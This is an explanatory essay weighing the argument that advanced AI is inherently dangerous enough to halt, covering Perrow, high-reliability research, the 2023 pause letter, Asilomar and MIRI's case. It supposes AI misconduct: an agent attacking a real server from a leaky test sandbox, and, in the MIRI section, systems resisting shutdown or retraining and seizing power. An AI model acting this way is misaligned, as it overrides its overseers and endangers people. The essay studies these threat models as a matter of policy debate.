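# Inherent danger as an argument for halting AI development

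## What it means to call a danger inherent

Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and legislators have proposed halting some or all development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some want time for governments to write rules, and some distrust the companies involved. Others make the argument from inherent danger, which holds that the danger lies in the technology itself, so no testing, monitoring or careful operation could make it acceptable.

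The argument that AI is inherently dangerous comes in several versions, which are easy to confuse. In a 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked for a pause to allow time to build safeguards. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research organisation, argued for an international halt to the pursuit of superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially exceeds humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Some theorists go further and try to prove that nobody could ever control such a system. An objection that defeats one of these positions may not apply to the others.

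### Taking away the mistakes

An inherent danger is one that would remain even if a system's developers and operators did everything right with the methods in question. An operational safeguard is a measure that people apply to a particular system or its use, such as testing, monitoring, access limits, security or staged release. AI companies already publish policies containing many such safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, compares a dozen of these policies. Their shared elements include capability thresholds that call for new precautions, protection against theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), measures against misuse, and conditions for halting deployment.

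To tell whether a danger is inherent, suppose that the operators make no mistakes, and ask whether the danger is still there.

An employee of an AI company might accidentally leak a password that a thief then uses to copy a model's weights. This danger is operational, however bad the consequences, because the theft could not happen by that route without the leak.

A wrongly configured test environment is nearly as simple a case. Engineers mean to test an agent (an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks by itself) in a sealed environment, but they leave an internet connection open and the agent breaks into somebody's real server. The right configuration would have prevented the break-in. However, the open connection explains only how the agent reached the server, not why it attacked, so one incident can involve both an operational failure and a possible inherent danger.

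Now suppose that a capable agent has learned a goal nobody intended, although its developers used the best training method they knew and the agent passed every test they knew of. The developers made no mistake that could be corrected, so the danger is inherent relative to their methods. The definition mentions methods because a better way of training or inspecting the agent might remove the danger. Whether real agents are like this is an empirical question that the test for inherence cannot settle.

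The hard case is a race that leaves too little time for testing. Two companies each expect the other to release first, so each cuts its testing from months to days. If "operators" means only the engineers, they may do everything right in the days they have, and the danger remains. If it also includes the executives and governments who set the pace, then rushing is itself the mistake, and the danger goes away once they stop rushing. The second reading seems better, because a law or an agreement could remove this danger without any technical discovery.

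Doing "everything right" has to mean doing what competent people could have known to do at the time. If it meant doing whatever would in fact have prevented the harm, hardly any danger would count as inherent. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) discusses the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft's legs unfolded during descent, they produced spurious signals, as engineers expected. The software treated these signals as a landing and shut down the engines, and the craft crashed. Every part worked as specified, but the designers had overlooked an interaction between parts that they could have examined, so this was still a mistake. An inherent danger would be one that no such examination could have caught, or that people could see coming but had no means to prevent.

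### The auditor's use of the word

In auditing, "inherent risk" means something else. The PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of American public companies, defines it in *Auditing Standard No. 8* as the susceptibility of a statement in the accounts to a material error "before consideration of any related controls". Risk managers pair it with "residual risk", the risk that remains after the controls. The State of Tennessee's *Inherent vs. Residual Risk* compares inherent risk to water above a filter and residual risk to the smaller pool below it.

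AI developers have adopted the auditor's distinction between inherent and residual risk. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a step called inherent risk assessment, followed by mitigation, an assessment of residual risk and a decision on whether to accept it. A high inherent risk in such a document is not a reason to stop, because it is assessed before any mitigation. Advocates of a halt claim that the residual risk would stay unacceptable even with the best possible mitigations. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* criticizes company policies along these lines and calls for them to address, among other things, how much risk remains after all available mitigations.

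### Four claims

Somebody who calls advanced AI inherently dangerous could mean any of four things.

The claim of impossibility is that no method, now or later, could keep superintelligence under control. One method that demonstrably worked would refute it, but experiments on existing systems cannot establish it, because however many methods fail, an untried one might work. Establishing it requires a general argument, ideally a proof whose assumptions hold for real machines.

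The claim about present methods is that superintelligence would be catastrophic if developers built it with today's techniques and understanding, though better methods may exist. MIRI makes this claim in *The Problem* (2024), which predicts human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like the field's current understanding or methods. The relevant evidence concerns what goals training produces, whether developers can detect and correct the wrong ones, and whether corrections that work on today's models would still work on far more capable ones. Nobody can observe the last of these in advance, so the claim always involves some extrapolation. Findings about one generation of training methods also may not hold for the next.

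The claim of insufficient knowledge is that nobody can yet show that such a system would be safe, whether or not it would be. This claim asserts the least about the machines. A critic can support it just by showing that each existing argument for safety is inadequate. But it justifies a halt only if the burden of proof is on developers to show safety before they build, and someone then has to decide how much evidence is enough. MIRI rejects the most demanding standard, a literal proof. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the website for the MIRI book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that such a proof is probably impossible even in principle and that MIRI is not asking for one. The page compares AI to a car heading for a cliff, not to a car with faulty seatbelts.

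The claim about conditions is that competition and weak institutions will keep developers from using adequate safeguards. It could be true even if a safe design already existed. The evidence for it comes from politics and economics, and concerns how companies behave when a rival is close behind, whether regulators have the staff and powers to check safeguards, and whether states keep safety agreements.

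By the test above, only the claim of impossibility and the claim about present methods are claims of inherent danger. The claim of insufficient knowledge leaves open whether there is one. The claim about conditions is that the danger would disappear if everyone behaved well, but they won't. This is hard to reconcile with the claim of impossibility, because it assumes that adequate safeguards could exist, even if nobody will use them. The other claims are easier to combine. For example, an advocate can believe both that present methods would fail and that companies would skip better ones.

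### The argument in steps

All four claims can serve in the same general argument for a halt:

1. The system would be catastrophic without adequate safeguards.
2. No adequate safeguard is available.
3. Nobody could undo the harm.
4. A halt is possible and would cost less than the harm.
5. Therefore development of the system should halt.

Premise 1 is a claim about inherent risk in the auditor's sense, which is the risk before any safeguards are applied. By itself it supports very little, because airliners would also be catastrophic without safeguards.

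Most of the dispute is over premise 2, because the word "available" is ambiguous. The claim of impossibility is that an adequate safeguard cannot exist. The claim about present methods is that none exists yet, and the claim of insufficient knowledge is that nobody can show that one exists. The claim about conditions is that one may exist, but developers will not use it. An argument is flawed if it supports one of these claims but its conclusion depends on another. For example, evidence that today's training methods fail does not justify a ban that would outlast those methods.

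Premise 3 matters because engineers have usually made technologies safe by letting them fail and then fixing the fault. If people could recover from a failure, a lack of adequate safeguards would be a reason to go slowly and learn, but they would learn nothing useful from a first failure that they could not recover from.

Premise 4 depends on an unstated probability. The choice between halting and continuing is easy for someone who is sure that the system would kill everyone. But someone who puts the chance at one in ten has to weigh that risk against the harms of a halt, including the loss of whatever good the technology would have done in the meantime. A halt may still be the better choice, but showing that requires an estimate of both. MIRI's own rule for risk management also weighs the two. Its criticism of company policies calls for halting any approach "whose estimated risk exceeds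 expected benefits".

The argument also has to be about the same kind of system throughout. Without additional premises, claims about superintelligence do not support halting the development of programs that translate text or forecast the weather.

### Perrow and the normal accident

The American sociologist Charles Perrow had made an argument of this form about nuclear power decades earlier. He prepared a paper for the presidential commission on the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and developed the idea in his book *Normal Accidents* (1984). He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from how a system is put together, even when they are rare. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), he wrote that they were bound to happen somewhere at some time, even in the best plants.

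Ohio University's *Book Review* of the 1984 book describes the sequence. A leak of perhaps a cup of water from a seal probably caused a false signal. Two pumps stopped, and the reactor lost its normal means of shedding heat. Emergency pumps started, but their flow was blocked by valves that had been closed for maintenance two days before, and a repair tag hid one of the two lights that would have shown the valves were closed. The reactor shut itself down, but nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat for days after a shutdown. As the pressure rose, a relief valve opened and then stuck open. A light on the control panel showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators thought this meant it had closed. Cooling water ran out through the valve for 140 minutes, until a third of the water was gone. The pump failure, the closed valves, the stuck valve and the misleading light all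 came within the first thirteen seconds.

The operators then cut back the emergency water supply, which made things much worse, and the presidential commission put most of the blame on them. Perrow disagreed. No instrument measured the water level in the core. The readings the operators had pointed to too much water in an adjoining tank, a recognised danger, and some of the manufacturer's experts would have advised them to do what they did. After the accident, the manufacturer issued new instructions against cutting back. Within months those instructions proved dangerous at another plant, and the manufacturer moved back towards the old ones. This episode may support Perrow better than any of the definitions, because even afterwards the experts could not settle what doing everything right would have meant.

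Perrow traced such accidents to two properties. A system has interactive complexity if separate failures can combine in ways nobody planned for and operators cannot at first understand. It is tightly coupled if trouble in one part quickly reaches the others because processes cannot wait, steps must follow a fixed order, and there is little slack. Complexity makes the accident hard to foresee, and tight coupling leaves no time to work out what is going on. Some systems have only one of these properties, such as a research firm, which is complex but loosely coupled, so people have time to sort out problems, or a dam, which is tightly coupled but simple.

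Perrow considered additional safeguards only a partial answer. A backup device covers failures that somebody anticipated, and it adds parts that can interact with the old ones. He also thought that no organisation could satisfy the conflicting demands of tight coupling and complexity. Tight coupling requires central control and fixed procedures, because one operator's improvisation can upset everything else, while complexity requires operators who are free to improvise, because no procedure covers the unforeseen.

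Calling a plant's danger inherent does not by itself imply that anyone should close the plant. Perrow charted technologies by their potential for catastrophe and the cost of doing without them, and recommended abandoning only nuclear power and nuclear weapons, which he rated as having high potential for catastrophe and low-cost alternatives. He put some shipping and DNA research in a middle group to restrict. He thought society should tolerate and improve chemical plants, even though they too are complex and tightly coupled. He judged nuclear power more harshly, partly because its victims would include bystanders and future generations, and partly because he thought it replaceable. In 1981 it supplied about twelve per cent of American electricity, and non-nuclear plants had more than twice that amount in spare capacity.

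So in Perrow's argument, inevitable accidents serve as premise 2 and cheap alternatives as premise 4. A 1985 review of *Normal Accidents* in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law* found the economic part weaker, since Perrow conceded that giving up nuclear power would cause serious disruption but did little to measure it. After the Fukushima disaster, Perrow still maintained that some complex systems "cannot be made safe, regardless of human effort" (*Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents*, 2011).

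### The reply from high-reliability research

In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, took the opposite approach and looked for organisations that ought to have had disasters but had not. In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Roberts names the three they studied: the US Navy's Nimitz-class aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system, and the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant.

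These organisations seemed to escape the bind Perrow saw between central control and improvisation by switching between the two. Routine decisions followed the hierarchy, but in an emergency whoever knew most took charge, whatever their rank. Staff trained continuously. On the carriers, a second crew member watched what the first was doing, and safety-critical information travelled by many channels at once (Roberts counts twenty communication devices). If practices like these explain the safety record, complexity and tight coupling do not make catastrophe unavoidable.

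That condition is doubtful. Roberts acknowledges that most of this research picks organisations because they look reliable, which makes it hard to tell whether their habits caused their success. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, studied the history of American nuclear weapons and found previously unknown near-accidents. In *Limits of safety*, he argues that redundant safety devices often produce hidden failures that affect several parts at once, and that people's interests within an organisation limit how much it learns from a close call. But as Leveson and colleagues point out, readers can take Sagan's near-accidents as proof either of luck or that the defences held.

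Leveson and colleagues, who come mostly from engineering, think both camps went wrong. Perrow rated whole industries, and his ratings fit the accident record poorly. He put nuclear weapons and aircraft in the most dangerous corner of his chart, yet no nuclear weapon had ever detonated by accident and airliners seldom crash. Mining, which he rated much less dangerous, has killed a great many people. They argue that complexity and coupling belong to particular designs, and that engineers can often choose other designs, so one reactor may be much safer than another. Engineers can replace a hazardous material or separate parts that need not interact, and neither step adds the complexity that Perrow feared from backups. Perrow had granted that better reactors were possible, but thought that the heat from spent reactions, which is the same in every power reactor, limited how much better they could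 get. The two sides therefore disagree about how much of the danger comes from fission itself and how much from the design of the reactor.

They criticise the high-reliability school just as sharply, arguing that the organisations it studied had advantages that most others lack entirely. In their view, air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately made it loosely coupled, with separate sectors and wide gaps between aircraft. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier may call off a landing, but that works because doing so is almost always safe. The organisations studied also understood their technology almost completely, and their equipment changed slowly. Safety was their main purpose, or at least did not compete with it, since the researchers visited the carriers in peacetime.

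Frontier AI companies do not have them either. They release new models every few months and compete to sell them, and how well they understand those models is disputed. The carriers' record is therefore weak evidence that careful operation would be enough to make superintelligence safe. The engineers' objection to Perrow is a bigger problem for advocates of a halt, at least those who condemn AI as a whole category, because to answer it they must say which features of which designs create the danger and why no other design could do without those features.

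## The 2023 open letter: a pause to build safeguards

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. GPT-4 was a language model that OpenAI, a Californian AI company, had released that month. The letter did not condemn AI as a whole. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. If the companies would not agree quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

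The laboratories and independent experts would spend the pause writing shared safety protocols for advanced AI, which outside experts would audit. The protocols were meant to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Meanwhile, developers and policymakers would work on new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, watermarks for synthetic media, liability for harm and public money for safety research. Companies could keep selling their existing models, and the institute encouraged research to make those models more accurate, more robust and easier to interpret.

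The letter left "more powerful" undefined, a problem that Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, raised in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (31 March 2023), the institute suggested a threshold on the computation used in a training run, since most researchers considered this a good proxy for a model's power. Very few companies could train at that scale.

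About 27,500 people had signed by early May, and the institute's page *FLI Open Letters* later put the count at 31,810. Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, advised on the draft and signed it. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who argues that nobody can control superintelligence, also signed. Soares and Yampolskiy hold much stronger views than the letter expresses, so the signatures are poor evidence of what the signatories thought about the danger.

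### What the letter's condition assumes

The institute's central condition was that people should develop powerful AI systems "only once we are confident" that the effects will be positive and "their risks will be manageable". The letter adds that this confidence must be "well justified" and must increase with the size of a system's potential effects. The condition depends on what people know, so a perfectly safe system could fail it because nobody had yet shown that it was safe. This is a claim of insufficient knowledge, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to build.

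The condition also presupposes that safeguards could be good enough. "Once" implies that the condition may be met, and a "manageable" risk is one that remains but people can keep within bounds. Anyone who thought no safeguard could ever work would have had little reason to ask for a six-month pause to write protocols.

In the letter, the institute also described recent AI systems as "digital minds" that nobody, including their creators, can understand, predict or reliably control. This is a milder criticism of present methods than MIRI's, which includes a prediction of catastrophe. The institute also complained of an "out-of-control race" between laboratories, which is a claim about the conditions of AI development. In the FAQ, it said it believed that the companies would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to continue, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve the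 pressure. The pause therefore had two purposes, neither of which requires the danger to be inherent. It would let rivals stop at the same moment, and it would give everyone time to produce the missing evidence of safety.

The proposal is weakest on when the pause should end. The six months would end on a fixed date, but the condition about confidence might take years to meet, or never be met. The words "at least" leave room for an extension, but the institute did not say who would decide on one, or what should happen if nobody was confident by then. It conceded in the FAQ that the work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". Bengio similarly called the pause a start and asked for better guardrails at a press conference for the letter, as Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* reports. If the condition is what matters, the halt should last until developers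 meet it. The institute took this approach in an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support.

The letter is also unclear about how much safety is enough. "Safe beyond a reasonable doubt" recalls the standard of proof in a criminal trial. But the institute cited as legal precedent a principle of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that AI systems should not pose "unreasonable safety risk", which is an easier test to meet. Most people accept the risk of driving as reasonable, but few would call driving safe beyond a reasonable doubt. "Manageable" seems closer to the OECD's standard, and a regulator applying it might allow a system that would fail the stricter test.

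### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference

In a footnote to the letter, the institute listed human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research (which can make pathogens more dangerous) and eugenics among the technologies that society had paused. Some of these are poor models for a temporary halt. People object to eugenics, for example, on moral grounds that no safety protocol would address. The FAQ contains a much better precedent, the halt that biologists called in 1974 on some experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA that researchers have joined from different sources).

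The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes how concern about recombinant DNA research began. The American biochemist Paul Berg was working with DNA from SV40, a virus that carries tumour genes. Robert Pollack, a colleague at another laboratory, worried that such genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium common in laboratories and the human gut. Berg put off further experiments because he could not be certain that he and his staff were safe. In 1973 other researchers gave *E. coli* a gene for resistance to an antibiotic, and the gene worked. Several biologists then asked the National Academy of Sciences to step in.

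In July 1974 Berg and a group of prominent colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to pause some recombinant DNA experiments. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* explains that the moratorium covered only two types of experiment, one that gave bacteria resistance they did not already have and one that joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria copy. Many scientists protested, but everyone complied.

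About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California, along with lawyers and 16 journalists, to decide whether to lift the moratorium. They had little data. Over the objections of some well-known participants, they concluded that the research should resume under strict guidelines. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued those guidelines in July 1976.

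The guidelines matched the containment to the experiment. They set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good laboratory practice (P1) to the airlocks, protective clothing and exit showers used for the most dangerous known pathogens (P4). They also set three levels of biological containment. The lowest required the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which is unlikely to settle in the human bowel. The next required a weakened strain, of which only about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. For the highest level, researchers also had to check the weakened strain by feeding it to animals. The physical measures are operational safeguards that depend on staff following the rules, while the weakened strain is a design change that limits the harm even when somebody spills a flask.

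Experience soon suggested that the dangers were small. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004), Berg wrote that researchers had since done hundreds of millions of experiments and that the technology had caused no documented hazard to public health.

Asilomar shows that a field can stop because it does not know enough, write rules and start again. It is much weaker evidence that rules can contain a serious danger, because this danger turned out to be slight. A sceptic could even call the moratorium a false alarm, though one that did fairly little harm. The timetable is also a problem for the institute, which expected AI laboratories to invent their protocols in six months. After Berg's letter, biologists took seven months to hold the conference and nearly two years to produce guidelines, even though they could borrow much of the containment from existing work with pathogens.

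Berg doubted that the Asilomar model would work for later controversies. He thought it had succeeded because the scientists doing the research raised the alarm themselves and settled the matter before lasting opposition formed. He considered newer disputes different, partly because economic self-interest often complicates them. The NIH also funded most of the research and could cut off a laboratory that broke the guidelines. No single funder had similar power over the AI companies in 2023.

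### Yudkowsky's answer in TIME

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, refused to sign the letter because he thought it understated the problem and asked for too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, published by TIME on 29 March, Yudkowsky (2023) conceded that a six-month moratorium would be better than none, but he saw no plan that six months would make possible. Researchers had taken more than sixty years to get from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe could well take at least half as long. That is only a rough comparison, but even if his estimate was ten times too high, the work would take three years.

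His central claim was about present methods. He argued that if anyone builds superhumanly intelligent AI "under anything remotely like the current circumstances", the most likely result is that everyone on Earth dies. He called the danger "intrinsic" to powerful systems that optimise hard for some outcome, but he did not think control was impossible. He wrote that people could in principle survive making something much smarter than themselves, and could build an AI that cares about them. This would take careful preparation, new scientific insights and probably some alternative to systems made of "giant inscrutable arrays" of numbers.

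Yudkowsky gave two main reasons why ordinary engineering would not make superintelligence safe. Progress in understanding what happens inside AI systems was far behind progress in making them capable, and nobody would survive a first failure with a hostile superintelligence (premise 3 of the general argument for a halt). The essay is short and relies heavily on analogies, such as a ten-year-old playing chess against a top chess program. He and Soares later made the case at length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

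He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He called for states to shut down the large computing clusters, track every GPU (the type of chip used for training), and cap the computation anyone may use to train a system. The cap would fall over time, because better algorithms get more out of the same computation. He wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

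Yudkowsky can accept a risk of nuclear war because he is nearly sure that everyone will otherwise die. Anyone less sure would have to estimate how much the policy raises the risk of nuclear war and lowers the danger from AI. The institute did not need to settle any of this, because a voluntary six-month pause has only small downsides in comparison.

Yudkowsky's proposed halt is indefinite but not necessarily permanent. By his reasoning, it should end once researchers have the understanding and designs he considers missing. His essay does not say how anyone would recognise that point, and the institute left a similar gap. They disagree mainly about whether developers could work out adequate safeguards for the next generation of systems in months or would first need decades of basic science.

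### Present harms and the charge of distraction

The letter also drew criticism from the opposite direction. The institute supported its statement that AI poses profound risks by citing *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and a colleague that criticised the rush to build ever larger language models. The four rejected the letter in a reply published on 31 March by DAIR (2023), a research institute that Gebru founded. They argued that the letter put hypothetical dangers from imaginary "digital minds" ahead of harms that were already happening. They listed these harms as the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, the flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands.

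They replied, in part, that the danger does not lie in the technology. The harms, they wrote, follow from what people and corporations do with automated systems, so accountability belongs with the builders, not "the artifacts". They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and model designs and take responsibility for their products' output. A pause on training larger models would do little about most of these harms, because the harms came largely from systems already on the market.

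They went too far in saying that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. The institute raised propaganda and job losses, objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders", and proposed watermarking, which they also supported. But it did not mention the workers or the data in the letter, and it acknowledged discrimination and bias only later, in the FAQ.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) used three online experiments with 10,800 participants to test whether warnings of extinction distract people from present harms. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines, with short lead texts, about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT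 had rewritten real headlines in a single newspaper style so that differences in the writing would not affect the answers. February participants rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. May participants rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how great its impact would be, and June participants rated all three.

The existential headlines made people more worried about existential risk, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. Capability ratings for immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in February and 0.12 in June, though the June increase was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. These ratings should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms.

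Only one result pointed towards distraction. In May, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed significance after the correction (adjusted p = 0.051). In the June experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction, with a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points, so a drop as large as the one in May is unlikely. However, the June experiment had no British participants.

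Respondents also considered AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read.

These results count against the simplest form of the charge, that people who hear about extinction stop caring about bias or lost jobs. They are weaker evidence about lawmakers and journalists, whose time is limited. A legislator who spent a year on extinction risk could neglect discrimination in hiring software while caring about it as much as before. The experiments also measured opinions only right after people had read a few headlines, so they don't show the effect of years of coverage.

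Campaigners for regulation may have a different reason to talk about nearer-term harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages centred on extinction have not mobilised the public in a lasting way, and that people become more concerned when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health.

### What the companies did

No pause took place. *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023) reported on 29 March that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI researchers, said only that it was helpful for people to debate approaches to safety. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and entrepreneur, called the moratorium a terrible idea. He argued that only governments could enforce it, and that halting technologies they did not understand would be bad policy.

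In April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an audience at MIT that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". According to SiliconANGLE (2023), he added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so "for some time". OpenAI may therefore have kept to the letter's wording for part of the six months, but on its own schedule and without shared protocols or outside checks. The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* reports that he also mentioned other work OpenAI was doing on top of GPT-4, which he thought raised safety issues the letter had left out. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and critic of the letter, expected the real damage to come from existing models making mistakes once companies connected them to the internet. A pause on training would not have addressed either problem.

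After the six months ended, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said the companies were "still going full steam ahead". He thought the letter had made people feel safe to voice such concerns, but complained that the United States still had no meaningful regulation (MIT Technology Review, *Six months on from the pause letter*, 2023). In its *Six Month Pause Expiry Press Release with Signatories* (2023), the institute criticised the companies for admitting that a pause might be necessary without saying when or how they would slow down.

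By then the Future of Life Institute was also asking for licences, which developers would get only by proving that their systems were safe, secure and ethical. Licensing would settle who had to be convinced of a system's safety, which the letter had left open. But the proposed licences were for deployment, so a company could still train a dangerous system before anyone had to approve it.

By the time OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the leading developers had written safety policies of the kind that METR compares. These policies cover some of what the institute wanted from the protocols, but each company wrote its own and can revise it, and no outside body has to confirm that the resulting systems are safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

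## The claim that present methods cannot make superintelligence safe

The safety policies that AI companies wrote after 2023 assume that enough testing, monitoring and correction can keep the risk from each new model acceptable. MIRI thinks this is false for superintelligence, even if a company follows its policy perfectly. Yudkowsky only sketched the reasons in *TIME*. MIRI sets them out in order in *The Problem*, and Yudkowsky and Soares wrote a version for the general public, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

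The argument has five premises:

1. AI progress will not stop at the human level.
2. AI systems far above that level will pursue goals persistently.
3. Present training methods do not reliably determine which goals.
4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would wipe out humanity.
5. Developers cannot learn from the first such failure, because nobody would survive to correct it.

MIRI combines the last premise with the third. The last premise deserves separate treatment because people who agree about how training works still disagree about how much they could learn from weaker systems.

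### The strength of the claim

In 2022 Yudkowsky published a list of about forty reasons to expect that a powerful AI would kill everyone. He wrote that he was not calling any of the difficulties "impossible in principle". He thought people could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple ideas that had turned out to work.

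Yudkowsky took his example of such an idea from the history of neural networks. Most networks once used a mathematical function called the sigmoid, which passes training signals poorly through many layers. A much simpler function, max(x, 0), works far better, but researchers took decades to discover and adopt it. He fears that people will build the first superintelligence with the equivalent of sigmoids and get no second try.

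He also set a low standard for success. He would accept an AI that could carry out a decisive feat of engineering with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. In his view, almost all the difficulty lies in getting the chance of killing everyone noticeably below certainty, and developers could then reduce it further with little more effort.

MIRI does not ask for proof of safety. Its *If Anyone Builds It* website illustrates the limits of proof with rowhammer, an attack on computer memory. An engineer might prove from a circuit diagram that no program can change a certain memory cell without writing to it. But a program can change the cell by rapidly rewriting the cells on either side, because the proof assumes an idealised machine and real cells disturb their neighbours electrically. MIRI therefore accepts that society must take some risks, but says that the risk from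 superintelligence is nowhere near small enough.

MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. The claim is about present methods, although the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* leaves out that condition. MIRI is therefore very confident about what would happen with present methods but fairly open about what better ones might achieve. Showing that safe superintelligence is possible would not refute MIRI, but showing that the risk is 20% would, even though most people would still find that risk appalling.

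### No ceiling at the human level

MIRI supports the first premise partly with evidence from games. Go programs went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program, began with no knowledge of the game and overtook every human player in three days. MIRI also points out that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and that developers can often enlarge an AI just by connecting more chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limited the growth of the human brain. AI systems can also help design their successors, which could accelerate progress.

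Informed critics mostly accept that AI can far exceed humans, but they dispute the pace. In *The Problem*, MIRI wrote that as soon as AI can do a task at all, or very soon afterwards, it "vastly outstrips" any human. Critics replied that this was false of chess, programming, essay writing and recognising dogs in photographs, and that it was true of Go only if one starts counting at the professional level. One of the essay's defenders conceded that the sentence was hyperbolic. The August 2025 posting also uses "vastly" in its passage on Go and protein structure, but the word is missing from that passage in the copy on MIRI's site, which was modified in December 2025.

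The pace of AI progress affects how much people could learn before superintelligence arrives, even if it doesn't limit how capable AI eventually becomes. If AIs about as good as human researchers existed for several years before much stronger ones, those AIs could work on safety, and governments would have time to react to them. William MacAskill, a philosopher who reviewed the book critically, commented on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Rob Bensinger, the main writer of *The Problem*. MacAskill's best guess there is that once AI fully automates AI research, a year will bring three to five years' worth of progress at current rates. He gives a 10–20% chance of a much larger acceleration.

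### Persistent goals

MIRI uses "goal-oriented behaviour" to mean only that a system keeps changing the world in ways that lead to a particular long-term outcome, which does not require feelings. Its example is Stockfish, the strongest chess program, which tries to win whatever its opponent does and changes its plans whenever something blocks them. MIRI thinks any system able to finish long, difficult projects must also keep its aim fixed while adapting its methods, because plans keep running into problems in a complicated world. AI companies are also deliberately training systems to behave this way because it is useful.

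For almost any goal, a system is more likely to succeed if it keeps running, keeps the same goal and controls more resources. A system that plans well enough will therefore tend to stop people from switching it off or retraining it, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), questions how much of this follows. He agrees that customers will want AIs that work towards outcomes over several years, but sees no obvious market for AIs that care about the whole future of the universe. He adds that customers will want an AI to pursue multi-year outcomes only when instructed, and that different copies will receive different instructions. Some valuable jobs, such as watching other AIs for suspicious behaviour, may need no long-term goal.

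Yudkowsky and Soares's second argument does not depend on what customers want. They expect an AI to end up with a huge mixture of preferences, at least one of them open-ended, so that it could always get a little more of what it wants by using more matter and energy. Carlsmith replies that an AI with some reason to seize power might still decide against it, because it might also be averse to the necessary steps or to the consequences of failing. The inference works only if a takeover would have almost no downside for the AI.

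That reply is persuasive for systems somewhat more capable than today's, which people could still restrain, but less so for superintelligence, which MIRI expects could take over easily. Carlsmith also concedes that some AIs will have long-term goals, so something has to hold those AIs back.

### What training instils

MIRI says that developers grow AI systems rather than design them. Developers choose a learning algorithm and training data, and the algorithm adjusts billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well. The score depends on behaviour, and many different sets of motives could produce the same good behaviour during training. Developers have no general method for installing a particular set or checking which one they got.

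Researchers divide the alignment problem into two parts. Outer alignment means choosing a goal that would be safe to pursue, and inner alignment means getting the chosen goal into the system. MIRI considers inner alignment the more fundamental problem and believes developers are still very far from being able to give a system the goal they choose.

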